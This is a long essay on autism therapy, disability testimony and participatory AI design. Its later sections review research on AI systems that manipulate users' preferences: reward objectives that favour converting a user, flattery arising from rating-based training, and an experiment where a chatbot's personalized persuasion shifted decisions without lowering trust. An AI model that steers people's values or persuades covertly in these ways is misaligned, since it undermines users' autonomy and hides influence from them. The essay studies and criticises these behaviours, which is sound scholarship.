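The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" for wrongs done to people as sources of knowledge. In one form, listeners believe a speaker less because of prejudice against the speaker's group. In another, people lack the shared concepts they need to understand their own experience. For example, an autistic teacher in 1985 had no common word for masking, so if she came home exhausted every day, she might have concluded that she was lazy.

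Robert Chapman and Havi Carel applied the idea to autism in *Neurodiversity, Epistemic Injustice, and the Good Human Life* (2022). They describe how, when autistic people say that their lives are going well, others conclude that they are either mistaken or not really autistic. In both cases, the listeners learn nothing about whether an autistic life can be good.

Dawson reports meeting both forms of dismissal. One prominent behavior analyst, she writes, treated intelligent autistic people who had never had ABA as mere anecdotes. An expert witness in a Canadian lawsuit over ABA funding told her that consulting autistic people about treatment would be absurd, like consulting people with intellectual disabilities, a comparison that dismissed both groups. These are her recollections of private conversations, but they are consistent with the near absence of autistic people from decisions about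 ABA at the time.

Professionals can also misread behavior when no one has spoken. *Neurodiversity as an epistemic stress test for psychotherapy and health care* (2026) argues that many services expect engaged clients to make eye contact, talk easily and show warmth, and so misjudge autistic clients who do none of these things.

This is the best argument for giving autistic people authority, but it supports some kinds of authority better than others. Autistic adults have direct evidence of what eye contact feels like or why rocking helps, but no special insight into whether a program increases children's vocabulary. People can also misjudge their own lives, for instance by lowering their expectations to fit what others allow. Fair treatment means giving testimony the weight it deserves, which may not be enough to settle the question. ASAN asks for something close to this in research. It wants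 each team to include several autistic people with varied support needs, and wants non-autistic colleagues to defer to them on whether autistic people would find a study's aims acceptable.

### The double empathy problem

In 2012 the autistic sociologist Damian Milton gave the name "double empathy problem" to the idea that autistic and non-autistic people each have trouble understanding the other, so a failed conversation is not simply the autistic person's fault. Sinclair had said much the same about parents and their autistic children. If Milton is right, training only the autistic person addresses only half of the problem.

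The theory predicts that autistic people should communicate well with one another. Crompton, Ropar and colleagues tested this in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (2020), using a version of the game Telephone. A researcher read a story about a bear's surreal adventure to the first person in a chain of eight, who retold it to the second, and so on. The researchers counted how many of the story's 30 details each person passed on. Some chains were all autistic, some were all non-autistic, and some alternated between the two.

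Autistic chains averaged 12.96 details, non-autistic chains 12.40 and mixed chains 8.92. Autistic people did as well among themselves as non-autistic people did, and information seemed to get lost only when the two groups mixed. Participants in mixed chains also reported less rapport (ease and enjoyment in the conversation), although the evidence for some comparisons was weak.

However, there were only three chains of each type, and one forgetful person early in a chain leaves everyone afterward with less to repeat. Much of the gap appeared at the first retelling, before any autistic person had passed anything on. Mixed chains always began with a non-autistic person who had heard the story from the researcher. Those three people may have simplified the story for an autistic listener, which would fit the theory, or they may have remembered it less well. The paper describes mixed chains as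 losing details faster, but its regression implies a slower loss after the poor start, about 1.6 details per person compared with 2.2 in non-autistic chains. When the researchers rescored each chain as a percentage of what its first member had passed on, mixed chains still did worse.

Crompton, Foster and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much larger scale in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025), registering their hypotheses and analyses in advance.

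| | 2020 study | 2025 replication |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 72 | 311 |
| Location | Edinburgh | Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas |
| Planned chains | 9 chains of eight | 54 chains of six |
| Material | One fictional story | One fictional and one factual passage |
| Knew whether others were autistic | Everyone | About two-thirds |
| First person in mixed chains | Always non-autistic | Autistic in half of them |
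| Effect of mixing the groups | Fewer details passed on | No significant difference |

The predicted breakdown in mixed chains did not appear. The data were more probable under a statistical model that ignored the type of chain than under one that included it, about eight times more for the fictional story and 125 times more for the factual passage. Autistic and non-autistic chains again did not differ overall, although autistic chains lost details from the fictional story slightly faster, a result nobody had predicted.

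The rapport results also give the theory little support. People retelling the passage reported the most rapport in chains of only non-autistic people, by more than 30 points on a 500-point scale, and about the same amount in autistic and mixed chains. These comparisons do not support the claim in the paper's discussion that autistic people particularly enjoyed talking to each other. Listeners who knew whether their partner was autistic reported about 20 points more rapport than those who did not.

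Crompton and colleagues suggest that their more varied sample may have hidden the effect of mixing, since people also differed in age, gender and ethnicity. Real conversations may also be harder than retelling a passage. Either explanation is possible, but the larger study deserves more weight than the original one, which had only nine chains. In *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, Wilks, Foster and colleagues (2025) had people teach each other to fold a puzzle toy into a dog and also found no disadvantage from mixing. Their 310 participants came from the same three sites as the larger study's, over nearly the same period, so most were probably the same people, and the result is not independent confirmation.

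Other research partly supports the theory. *Communication in Autistic Adults*, a 2025 review, cites evidence that more mutual gaze goes with higher rapport between non-autistic people but lower rapport between autistic people. If that holds up, more seconds of eye contact may indicate less rapport between autistic friends. Crompton and colleagues also cite studies in which non-autistic people quickly formed negative impressions of autistic people and misread their feelings. Those findings support the claim about other people's reactions, even if the two groups exchange information without difficulty.

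Research on the timing of conversation is harder to interpret. *Turn-Taking Transitions in Conversations Among Autistic–Autistic, Non-Autistic–Non-Autistic, and Mixed-Neurotype Adult Pairs* (2026) found fewer gaps between speakers in autistic pairs and longer gaps in mixed pairs. *Consistently longer silent gaps in autistic speaker pairs across three conversational contexts* (2026) found longer silences in autistic pairs. The first paper presents its results as support for double empathy, and the second describes its results as compatible with the theory. If both findings fit the theory, it is probably too vague about timing for such studies to test it.

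Livingston, Hargitai and Shah make a broader version of this complaint in *The double empathy problem* (2024). They argue that researchers have defined the idea poorly and confused it with other concepts, and they advise against using it in practice for now. Bollen and van Grunsven reply in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis* (2025) that critics apply a double standard, because research that blames autistic people's lack of empathy is just as muddled. One review found 31 definitions of empathy in autism research. Bollen and van Grunsven add that lifelong masking may spoil communication even between two autistic people.

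The charge of a double standard is fair and weakens the older theory, but it isn't evidence for the newer one. The point about masking may also be right, but supporters could use it to explain away almost any poor result from autistic pairs. For now, the experiments are good evidence that many autistic adults can communicate effectively with each other, but they only weakly support the claim that mixing the groups causes a special breakdown. Participants in both chain experiments could speak and had above-average IQs overall, so the results provide little information about people with the greatest support needs.

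The rights argument does not depend on Milton's theory, because hand-flapping would hurt no one even if autistic people did have more trouble with conversation.

### The main objections

Critics such as Manuel Casanova point out that some traits, such as head-banging and eye-gouging, would be harmful however accepting society became. But advocates claimed only that many of the targeted traits are harmless. Ne'eman supports treating self-injury and teaching communication, and ASAN accepts redirecting a dangerous stim toward a safer one. The objection is stronger in less obvious cases. A boy who spends six hours a day spinning a wheel is not injuring himself, but he may be missing a great deal. This time, Ne'eman's opportunity-cost argument favors intervention. A therapist could offer him other things to do and see what he chooses, without aiming to eliminate the spinning.

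Behavior analysts argue for preparing children for the world as it is, which challenges the claim that changing the child puts the burden on the wrong party. Advocates can answer that adults who always adapt the child will never learn whether the school could have changed. This is persuasive about policy, but a family can't wait a generation for classmates to become more accepting. A fair compromise would be to explain how others may react and teach ways to handle it, while leaving the person free to ignore the advice. ASAN accepts something similar, since it supports giving neutral information about social situations but opposes training people to act non-autistic.

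Autistic people who want treatment, or even a cure, can agree that flapping is harmless and still challenge the movement's authority to decide for them. Dwyer recalls that an online community in the 1990s respected autistic members who supported cures, but says that people with unpopular opinions today often face attacks and exclusion. A movement that protests when professionals discount autistic people's testimony should not discount that testimony itself when it is unwelcome. ASAN's guidance leaves some room for individual wishes. In its example, a person keeps hitting their speech device while stimming and wants to stop because they cannot communicate. ASAN would help that person find another stim, such as squeezing a toy, but it still rejects eliminating stimming as a goal, so an adult who wanted to stop entirely would get little support.

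The last objection is that the movement speaks for people it rarely hears from. This also challenges the movement's claim to authority, and it applies even to autistic people who can answer surveys. ASAN's list of unacceptable practices includes using toys or favored objects as rewards, yet most autistic adults in the 19-goal survey endorsed natural rewards, which can include toys. ASAN calls newer forms of ABA no more acceptable than the old ones, but the autistic adults surveyed by D'Agostino and colleagues were on average lukewarm about ABA-based early intervention, not firmly against it. An advocacy group may have good reasons to be stricter than its constituents, but it should not present its position as theirs.

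For people who cannot state their goals, ASAN would have the team around them make its most reasonable guess, based on what the person seems to want now and what would best allow them to direct their own life. This is close to the substituted judgment that courts ask of guardians, with a stronger preference for future independence. People who know the individual, many of them non-autistic, would still make the decision. ASAN can reasonably insist that they not choose a goal just because it would make the person look more typical. It has a much weaker claim to know what a particular nonspeaking man wants instead, and in its guidance it calls for more research with nonspeaking people as partners.

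## The case for each person's own judgment

Autistic adults disagree about therapy, and so do parents and behavior analysts. Letting any one of these groups decide means overruling some of its members. In the 19-goal survey, 20% of autistic adults endorsed increasing eye contact. A rule based on the majority's view would deny help to a man who wants to practice eye contact before job interviews. The obvious alternative is to help him without imposing the goal on anyone else.

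On this view, a change counts as an improvement if the person undergoing it wants it, or would endorse it after careful thought. The two conditions can conflict. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish that he didn't. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called such a wish a second-order desire. A coach that respects the smoker's considered judgment would help him lose the craving.

The main reason to defer to individuals is that they have to live with the result. They also know things about their own lives that no survey covers, such as how tired a day of small talk leaves them. But this standard gives little direct guidance about people who cannot state a view, because someone else has to interpret what they want.

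AI users disagree at least as much as autistic adults do. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analyzed how 1,500 people in 75 countries would instruct an AI model to behave. Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of them requested. The 49% who requested it meant different things by it, including citing sources, giving expert opinion and sharing unpopular views. The answers averaged only 40 words, so they probably reflect first thoughts. Still, a developer who averaged these people's preferences could produce an assistant that suits few of them.

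### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision in October 2026, built around five values: limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's agency, acting with care and staying faithful to what people intend. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI explains faithfulness to intent as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them", and supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

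OpenAI, as quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), rejects two extremes. A model that follows instructions only literally, or tries to win immediate approval, will fail people in situations they did not foresee. A model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. OpenAI therefore allows the model to warn a user who may later regret sending an angry email, but not to substitute its forecast of that regret for the user's own reflection and decision.

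OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) gives a reason for this restraint. If the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

Anthropic also relies on reflective endorsement in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It asks Claude to care about users' long-term well-being as well as their immediate requests, and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally lean toward their autonomy. Anthropic accepts users' reliance on Claude if they would endorse it on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has said they want to learn should get a different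 kind of help. The constitution also rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's reason.

Under either document, an assistant could help one autistic user practice eye contact and help another stop masking. The two users would have opposite objectives, and neither would need the approval of a profession or a movement. This is an advantage over any single rule about eye contact.

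In practice, though, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the work within whatever limits remain. A company that sells social skills training could therefore choose eye contact as the goal before any user arrives. OpenAI also says that its current models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases.

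One difficult case is when the assistant has partly shaped a user's considered judgment. After months of coaching, a user may sincerely endorse goals that the coaching taught her to value.

### When the intervention changes the judge

Nora, an imaginary 24-year-old autistic woman, spends most evenings mapping old tram networks and discussing them online. Her employer offers her an AI coach that would train her to enjoy parties and small talk. She would lose most of her interest in trams. Her ratings of the two lives, out of ten, would change with the training:

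| | Untrained life | Trained life |
|---|---|---|
| Nora before training | 5 | 2 |
| Nora after training | 1 | 6 |

If the developers want the highest rating at the end of the year, they will train Nora, because she would then rate her life 6 instead of 5. If they go by her original values, they will not train her, because by those values she rates the trained life 2 and her present life 5. Both calculations use Nora's sincere judgment of her own life.

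Relying on the earlier Nora protects her from becoming someone she does not want to be, but it would also block changes that many people would welcome. Suppose a man who gambles every night gives life with and without gambling the same four ratings that Nora gave. Many people who would protect Nora's trams would still want the coach to help him stop.

Relying on the later Nora's judgment is appealing because she has lived both lives. But any program that reliably made her grateful would then pass, whatever else it did to her. If developers trained the coach on final ratings, they would reward it for producing a person who approves.

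A rule that requires both the earlier and the later Nora to agree would forbid the training, because the earlier Nora objects. It would also forbid the gambler's treatment. Whenever the two selves disagree, the rule keeps things as they are, which favors anyone who prefers no change.

One compromise is to take a weighted average of the ratings. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends giving weight to past, present and future selves. Let *w* be the weight on the later Nora and 1 − *w* the weight on the earlier one. If both rate both lives, the trained life scores 2(1 − *w*) + 6*w* and the untrained life scores 5(1 − *w*) + *w*. The trained life scores higher if *w* is more than 3/8.

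But the Nora who rates the untrained life 1 will exist only if the training goes ahead, so without it nobody will ever feel that dissatisfaction. If her rating is left out, the untrained life scores 5 whatever the value of *w*, and training scores higher only if *w* is more than 3/4. With equal weights, the developers would train Nora on the first calculation (4 against 3) but not on the second (4 against 5). The average depends on a philosophical choice about whether a merely possible person's complaint counts. It also assumes that a 6 means the same thing before and after training, which nobody can easily check.

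### Eight candidate objectives

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the problem mathematically. Reinforcement learning usually assumes one fixed reward function. In this model, a person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, can change, and each state has its own reward function. The AI's actions can alter that state as well as the outside world. The same event can then be worth −100 to a person today and 100 to them next month, so the developer has to decide which values to count.

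In their simplest example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob objects at first, so the first exposure scores −100. That exposure also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at 100, so three exposures total 100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible reward functions and cannot go back after the change. If the person's average reward after the change would be higher than any average they could have had without it, a system that adds up reactions as they occur will favor the change over a long enough period. Nora meets this condition, because 6 is more than 5. If she rated the first month of training 2 and every later month 6, the trained life would total 26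 by the end of the fifth month, and the untrained life 25.

The paper compares eight objectives. Applied to Nora, and assuming that her tastes would stay the same without the coach, they give these results:

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Train Nora? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Yes, over a long enough period | Favors making people easier to please |
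| Final reward | The person at the end, judging the whole period | Yes | Ignores earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | No | Locks in early values and may cause later misery |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | No | Gives up on improving on that natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the AI leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | No | Often permits only inaction |
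| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | No | Allows quick manipulation and prevents planning |
| Privileged reward | One set of values chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose the values |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that could come about | No | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward resembles the usual method of training chatbots on human ratings, because raters judge an answer after reading it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why chatbots flatter people. An answer that persuades the rater to like it scores well whether or not it deserves to.

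Initial reward can go wrong in two ways, even though it seems to remove any motive for manipulation. Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot, at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that learned his preferences on the first day might keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them. Derek, whom the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

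A system that considers only the next step does not solve the problem either. Clickbait pleases a user for a moment and disappoints them later, so such a system would keep serving it.

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow good influence and exclude bad influence. The system may act only if the result scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the options that pass, it chooses one that cannot be improved for one version of the person without making things worse for another. A reading lesson that a child would approve of both before and after should pass. Bob's conversion fails because the original Bob objects. Nora's training also fails, and in both cases the system can only do nothing.

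These deliberately tiny examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real users. But the model assumes the developer already knows everyone's preferences and how they will change. The difficulty remains even with this unrealistic advantage, so better data alone will not remove it. The paper also points out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable, as happened with the gambler. A formula that uses only the ratings therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

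Doing nothing also needs scrutiny as a baseline. An autistic boy in a loud classroom will change whether or not anyone gives him therapy, perhaps by learning to hide his distress. Treating that outcome as neutral would favor the way the school already runs. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice, but they remain cautiously optimistic about AI because people often help one another acceptably without a complete theory of how.

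### Limits on how a system may change someone

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) assume that AI systems will inevitably change what people want. They propose that a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only in ways that satisfy five criteria.

Inner coherence means the system should not create conflict among a person's momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values. The coach would be doing badly if Nora learned to seek out parties but still thought of herself as a solitary person and felt torn every weekend. Reflective endorsement means the person approves of what happened when looking back at the end. Bounded influence limits how much and how fast someone's preferences change, compared with a reference case such as lessons from a human tutor.

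Epistemic integrity means that the system must not add to factual errors that shape what the person wants. A coach that falsely told Nora her colleagues disliked her would violate this principle. Finally, empowerment under uncertainty means that the less sure the system is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open. For Nora, that might mean protecting her time with the tram forum until she is sure she no longer wants it.

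These criteria exclude some bad methods that final ratings would miss, especially deception. But reflective endorsement relies on the later self's judgment, so honest training that left Nora happy to be different would pass. Bounded influence might still stop it if the designers set a low enough cap, but the cap limits the size of a change regardless of its direction, so it could also stop the gambler's recovery.

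Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is insufficient when someone's existing course reflects addiction, violence or discrimination, and that deciding which changes count as improvements remains a normative choice. They also leave open where to set the caps and how to measure preferences. Their proposal is a theoretical sketch, useful mainly because a developer who adopted it would have to write those choices down.

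### Changed decisions and unchanged ratings

Capping influence requires a way to detect it. Companies often ask users whether they like and trust a product, but a recent experiment suggests that such questions can miss influence entirely.

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three anonymized drug company stocks, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. Real market data supported several reasonable rankings. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of what the participant thought. Participants were split into four groups of 60. In one group, the AI matched its conversational style to each participant's personality. In another, it framed its arguments around their circumstances and values. The third group got both kinds of personalization, and the fourth got neither. The recommendation and the evidence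 stayed the same throughout.

Personalized arguments raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. They also roughly doubled the odds of a larger move toward the AI's ranking (plausible range 1.2 to 3.4 times). Matching the AI's style had no reliable effect on decisions. Neither kind of personalization detectably changed any of seven ratings of the AI, including perceived correctness, likeability and two kinds of trust.

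The participants noticed the personalization and reported feeling more influenced. Those who began further from the AI's ranking moved more toward it, even though they judged its advice less correct. This casts doubt on the idea that users can protect their own judgment as long as the system is open about what it does.

A sample of 240 could miss small changes in the ratings, and one conversation about stocks is very different from a year of coaching about how to live. The experiment also measured a choice rather than a lasting preference. Still, it shows that steady approval is poor evidence that people were not influenced. Rahman and colleagues recommend tracking changes in decisions alongside ratings. In Nora's case, the developers should have recorded what she wanted before the coaching began, because her later satisfaction would not show how much that had changed.

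### Adaptive preferences

Nora's coach would change her deliberately, but hardship can also change what people want. An adaptive preference is one that a person forms by adjusting to limited options or pressure, so it may be a poor guide to what is good for them. The social theorist Jon Elster made the idea famous in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour.

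Elster distinguished this unconscious adjustment from learning and from deliberate efforts to change one's own desires. The difference can show when the options return. The fox would presumably want the grapes again if someone lowered the branch, whereas a person who has tried grapes and disliked them would not. Suppose an autistic woman says she prefers to be alone, but the only company she has known is classmates who bullied her. A few evenings with kinder people would be a fair test of whether her preference is sour grapes. If she still prefers to be alone afterward, that explanation becomes much less plausible.

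The philosopher Serene Khader developed a stricter account in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). For Khader, a preference is inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change under better conditions. Her main examples are women in poverty, such as those who eat less so that male relatives can eat more. She thinks people with such preferences still have the capacity to choose. She wants aid workers to discuss the preference with them and improve their circumstances, and she warns that suspecting a preference is inappropriately adaptive does not give aid workers permission to overrule it.

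Khader's account requires some shared idea of basic flourishing. People can agree fairly easily that hunger and untreated wounds are incompatible with it, so the account could justify questioning a man who says he does not mind injuring himself. It gives far less reason to question someone who likes flapping his hands, because few plausible ideas of basic flourishing rule out hand-flapping.

In *The Minority Body*, Elizabeth Barnes argues that critics who dismiss disabled people's satisfaction as adaptive, on the grounds that disability is bad, have assumed what the testimony was supposed to help settle. A prejudiced society could dismiss any contented minority in the same way. Her argument allows that some disabled people may have adaptive preferences, but it requires independent evidence, such as a lack of options or signs of pressure, before anyone sets aside a particular person's testimony.

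### The disability paradox

Each person's own judgment matters because many people with serious disabilities report a good quality of life when outsiders expect them to be miserable. Sociologists call this the disability paradox. Albrecht and Devlieger, who popularized the term in 1999, interviewed 153 disabled people and reported that 54.3% of those with serious and persistent disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent.

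Outsiders can greatly underestimate how people with a disability judge their own lives. Gerhart and colleagues (1994) asked emergency care workers to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury, and only 18% thought they would be glad to be alive. Among people who had such an injury, 92% were glad. Bruno and colleagues (2011) surveyed people with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralyzed but fully conscious. Of the 65 who gave usable answers, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy.

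When healthy people imagine these lives, they probably focus on what they would lose, overlook what would remain, and underestimate how far people learn new skills and find new interests. But part of the gap may arise because people come to use the scale differently, since "good" may mean something different after years in a hospital. Happier people may also be more willing to answer surveys, and only about half of those contacted in the locked-in study replied.

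Later judgments can also be wrong. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) compared people who had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, with people who used to have one. The former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than the current patients did, although both groups had lived with it. People may remember an earlier life as worse than it was, so the trained Nora's rating of 1 for her tram-mapping days may be too harsh.

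These studies concern physical conditions, most of which people developed after years without them. Autistic people have been autistic all their lives, so a contented autistic adult has not adjusted to the loss of a non-autistic life, though they may have adjusted to how other people treated them. The figures therefore cannot show that autistic people are satisfied, but they are a strong reason to ask autistic people instead of relying on outsiders' forecasts.

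### Choices that people cannot judge in advance

The earlier Nora has the opposite problem from the former patients, because she has never lived the life she rates at 2. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Her best-known example is a chance to become a vampire. Everyone who has accepted says it is wonderful, but they are judging it as vampires. Paul thinks becoming a parent can be similar.

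If Paul is right, Nora has no sound basis for comparing the two lives before she starts. Her 2 is a guess about how a changed person would feel. Paul suggests that people facing such choices can decide whether they want to discover what the new life is like, without claiming to know how good it will be. Nora could reasonably decline, though a man tired of his own company could just as reasonably accept.

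A common objection is that people can learn from others who went first. If 90 out of 100 similar women were glad they had used the coach, Nora should take that seriously, but the coach itself may have made them glad, as in the vampire example. She would learn more from knowing how many of them had wanted to change beforehand, how many quit, and whether those who quit were glad they had stopped.

A short trial would help with part of the problem. After a month of parties, Nora would know what parties are like for her now, and she could stop if she hated them. But she couldn't test what it is like to have stopped caring about trams in the same way, because by the time she knew, she might not want to go back.

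### A charge that applies to both sides

People on both sides of the dispute over autism therapy accuse the other side's witnesses of having distorted preferences. Ruth, an imaginary adult who never had therapy, lives alone, has two close friends and says she likes her life. A critic may say she has settled for little because nobody taught her to manage more. Daniel, also imaginary, had intensive ABA from age three, works in a busy office and says he is grateful. A critic may say therapists rewarded him for thousands of hours until he valued what they valued.

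Either critic could be right. But some observers apply the charge to only one witness, believing Daniel and explaining away Ruth's testimony, or the reverse. They are not using testimony as evidence, because no answer from the witness they distrust could change their minds.

It is fairer to ask them both the same questions. Did Ruth know that other ways of living were open to her, and could she have had help if she wanted it? Does Daniel know autistic adults who stim openly at work, and does he feel free to do the same? Would either of them upset a parent or lose a service by giving a different answer? The charge against Ruth weakens if she tries a social club and happily returns to her quiet evenings, and the charge against Daniel weakens if he spends a year among people who would accept him either way and is still grateful.

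These questions can reveal pressure in the present, but they can't show what Daniel would have become without therapy. He was three when it began, so unlike Nora he has no earlier adult judgment to compare with his present one. His gratitude is good evidence that his life is going well by his own standards. It is much weaker evidence that the therapy made it go well, and weaker still that another three-year-old should have the same program. Ruth's contentment is similarly weak evidence against therapy for a child with different needs. Daniel and Ruth are each the best available judge of what should happen next in their own lives, such as whether Daniel should keep practicing eye contact or Ruth should start.

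## The case for designing AI systems with the people affected

Daniel can decide whether to keep practicing eye contact, but if he practices with an app, its designers have already decided what counts as progress. Participatory design would involve people like him earlier. The people a system will affect help make it and have some share in the decisions.

### What developers have built for autistic people

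Most robots for autistic people have been designed to teach them. In *Love, Joy, and Autism Robots*, Hundt, Ohlson and colleagues (2024) examined 12 reviews of this research and found that the field mostly tried to make autistic people behave more typically. Eye-contact training was the most common use. The team compared this focus with a survey in which autistic people in Scotland ranked 25 topics for research. Treatments and interventions came 24th. Mental health and well-being came first, followed by diagnosis, lifelong services and public attitudes toward autistic people.

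A low ranking is weaker evidence against the robots than Hundt and colleagues suggest. People can want a service and still think researchers should study something else first. The survey also grouped ABA and social skills training with gentler approaches. Still, engineers concentrated on a topic that the autistic respondents ranked near the bottom. Only one review seriously considered autistic people's priorities, and autistic people had helped to produce it.

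In the doctoral dissertation *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, Rizvi (2025) analyzed 142 papers from 2016 to 2022 on robots for autistic users. About 86% of the papers concerned diagnosis or treatment. Nearly 90% included no autistic people in the design stage. In 17.7%, researchers ignored autistic people's perspectives at every stage and consulted only therapists, caretakers or special educators. The percentages have slightly different bases, but together they suggest that in about seven in ten papers, researchers involved autistic people only after the design stage. Earlier research had found that autistic children prefer robots that do not look human, yet only 13.9% of the studies used such robots.

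Rizvi counts any robot for therapy or skills training as an attempt to make autistic people conform. That is too broad, since a robot could teach a child to ask for a break. But the figures on who took part in designing the robots do not depend on this classification.

Some people who build AI have never thought about autistic users. In *I Hadn't Thought About That*, Rizvi, Smith and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 American researchers, designers and engineers who work on human-like AI, such as chatbots and robots. Twelve had not considered the access needs of neurodivergent users, a group that includes autistic people and people with ADHD, and twelve did not discuss how their work might affect other people's ideas of normal communication. One thought text-only conversation was too robotic, although many autistic people prefer text because it is clear. Another suggested "extra persuasive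 intervention tools" for neurodivergent users, assuming that they lacked motivation. The most common barrier to accessible design was the employer's priorities. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are, but they do show how a designer can build a social norm into a product without deciding to.

### AI coaches and chatbot advice

Chatbots can now do some of the coaching that researchers once used robots for. Koegel, Ponder and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*, ran a randomized trial of Noora, a program that gives users a statement to answer and then comments on their reply. The participants, aged 11 to 35, were supposed to practice on ten statements a day, five days a week, for four weeks. Those assigned to Noora gave more empathetic replies than those on a waiting list, including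 in ordinary conversation afterward.

The researchers chose empathetic replies as the main outcome. They also asked participants how comfortable they felt in conversation and whether they liked the program. These additions are useful, but someone who has learned to say "that sounds hard" at the right moment would score well on the main measure even if they hadn't become closer to anyone.

Many people ask general chatbots for social advice. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested whether mentioning autism changes the answer. The study turned 12 documented stereotypes into questions of the form "Should I do A or B?" and generated 345,000 responses from six models. When the user mentioned being autistic, the models more often recommended avoiding social events, confrontations, new experiences and romantic relationships.

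Here too, the researchers chose the outcome to measure, the change in advice after disclosure. This measure can detect different treatment, but not whether a particular answer was bad. An exhausted user may be relieved to hear that skipping a party is fine, while a user who hoped to start dating may give up because of stereotyped advice. The team also interviewed 11 autistic people and concluded that such advice mixes affirmation with stereotyping.

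A chatbot can also make the opposite mistake and push a user to conform. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026) analyzed social media posts about autistic people's use of ChatGPT. The posts suggest that ChatGPT provides essential help in dealing with a mostly non-autistic world, but the paper warns of "automated masking", in which the chatbot's wording replaces the user's own voice. The study had no numerical outcome. Users decided what to post about, and the researchers decided which uses to call masking.

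*How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) proposes an instruction that forbids a model to tell autistic users to act normal. It cites earlier studies that link masking to psychological distress and treat it as a way of coping with stigma rather than a free choice. Applied strictly, however, the rule could stop a chatbot from helping a man who wants to practice eye contact before job interviews. It would be safer for the model to ask what he wants before giving advice.

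### Why the people affected should have a say

One argument for participation is that affected people know about harms that others miss. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) gives the examples of a chatbot that tells a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done, and one that gives someone with agoraphobia, a fear of situations such as leaving home, a long list of everything that could go wrong outdoors. Ordinary safety tests look for slurs and threats, and neither answer contains any. Two automated filters flagged only 1% and 2% of the responses that the study's human raters had labeled harmful.

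The other argument is that people are owed a say in decisions that affect their lives, even if someone else could decide well for them. If a company could predict every complaint autistic users would make, it would no longer need to ask them for information, but it would still be deciding alone how thousands of children should learn to behave.

The two arguments require different things of a developer. Interviews may be enough to gather knowledge, and the developer can ignore inconvenient answers. Respecting a claim to a say means giving up some control, but not giving the people affected the final word on everything, because parents, siblings and teachers also live with the results of a child's therapy app.

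### How much power each form of participation transfers

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on involving residents in urban programs, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. Its eight rungs rise from manipulation to citizen control. Arnstein placed consultation in the middle, among the forms she called tokenism, because officials can listen and then do what they had already planned. She called the second-lowest rung "therapy", where officials invite people to take part but treat them as the problem to be cured. A workshop that claimed to consult autistic children while training them to accept a robot would belong on this rung.

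The forms of participation used in AI design fit roughly onto the same ladder. The table applies them to an imaginary robot that teaches eye contact.

| Form | What autistic participants could do | What the company would still control | Closest rungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Explain that the drills are unpleasant | Every decision | Consultation |
| Co-design | Help choose the activities and the measure of success | Usually the purpose and the budget | Placation or partnership, depending on who decides |
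| Veto | Remove eye contact from the robot's goals | Everything the participants do not reject | Delegated power |
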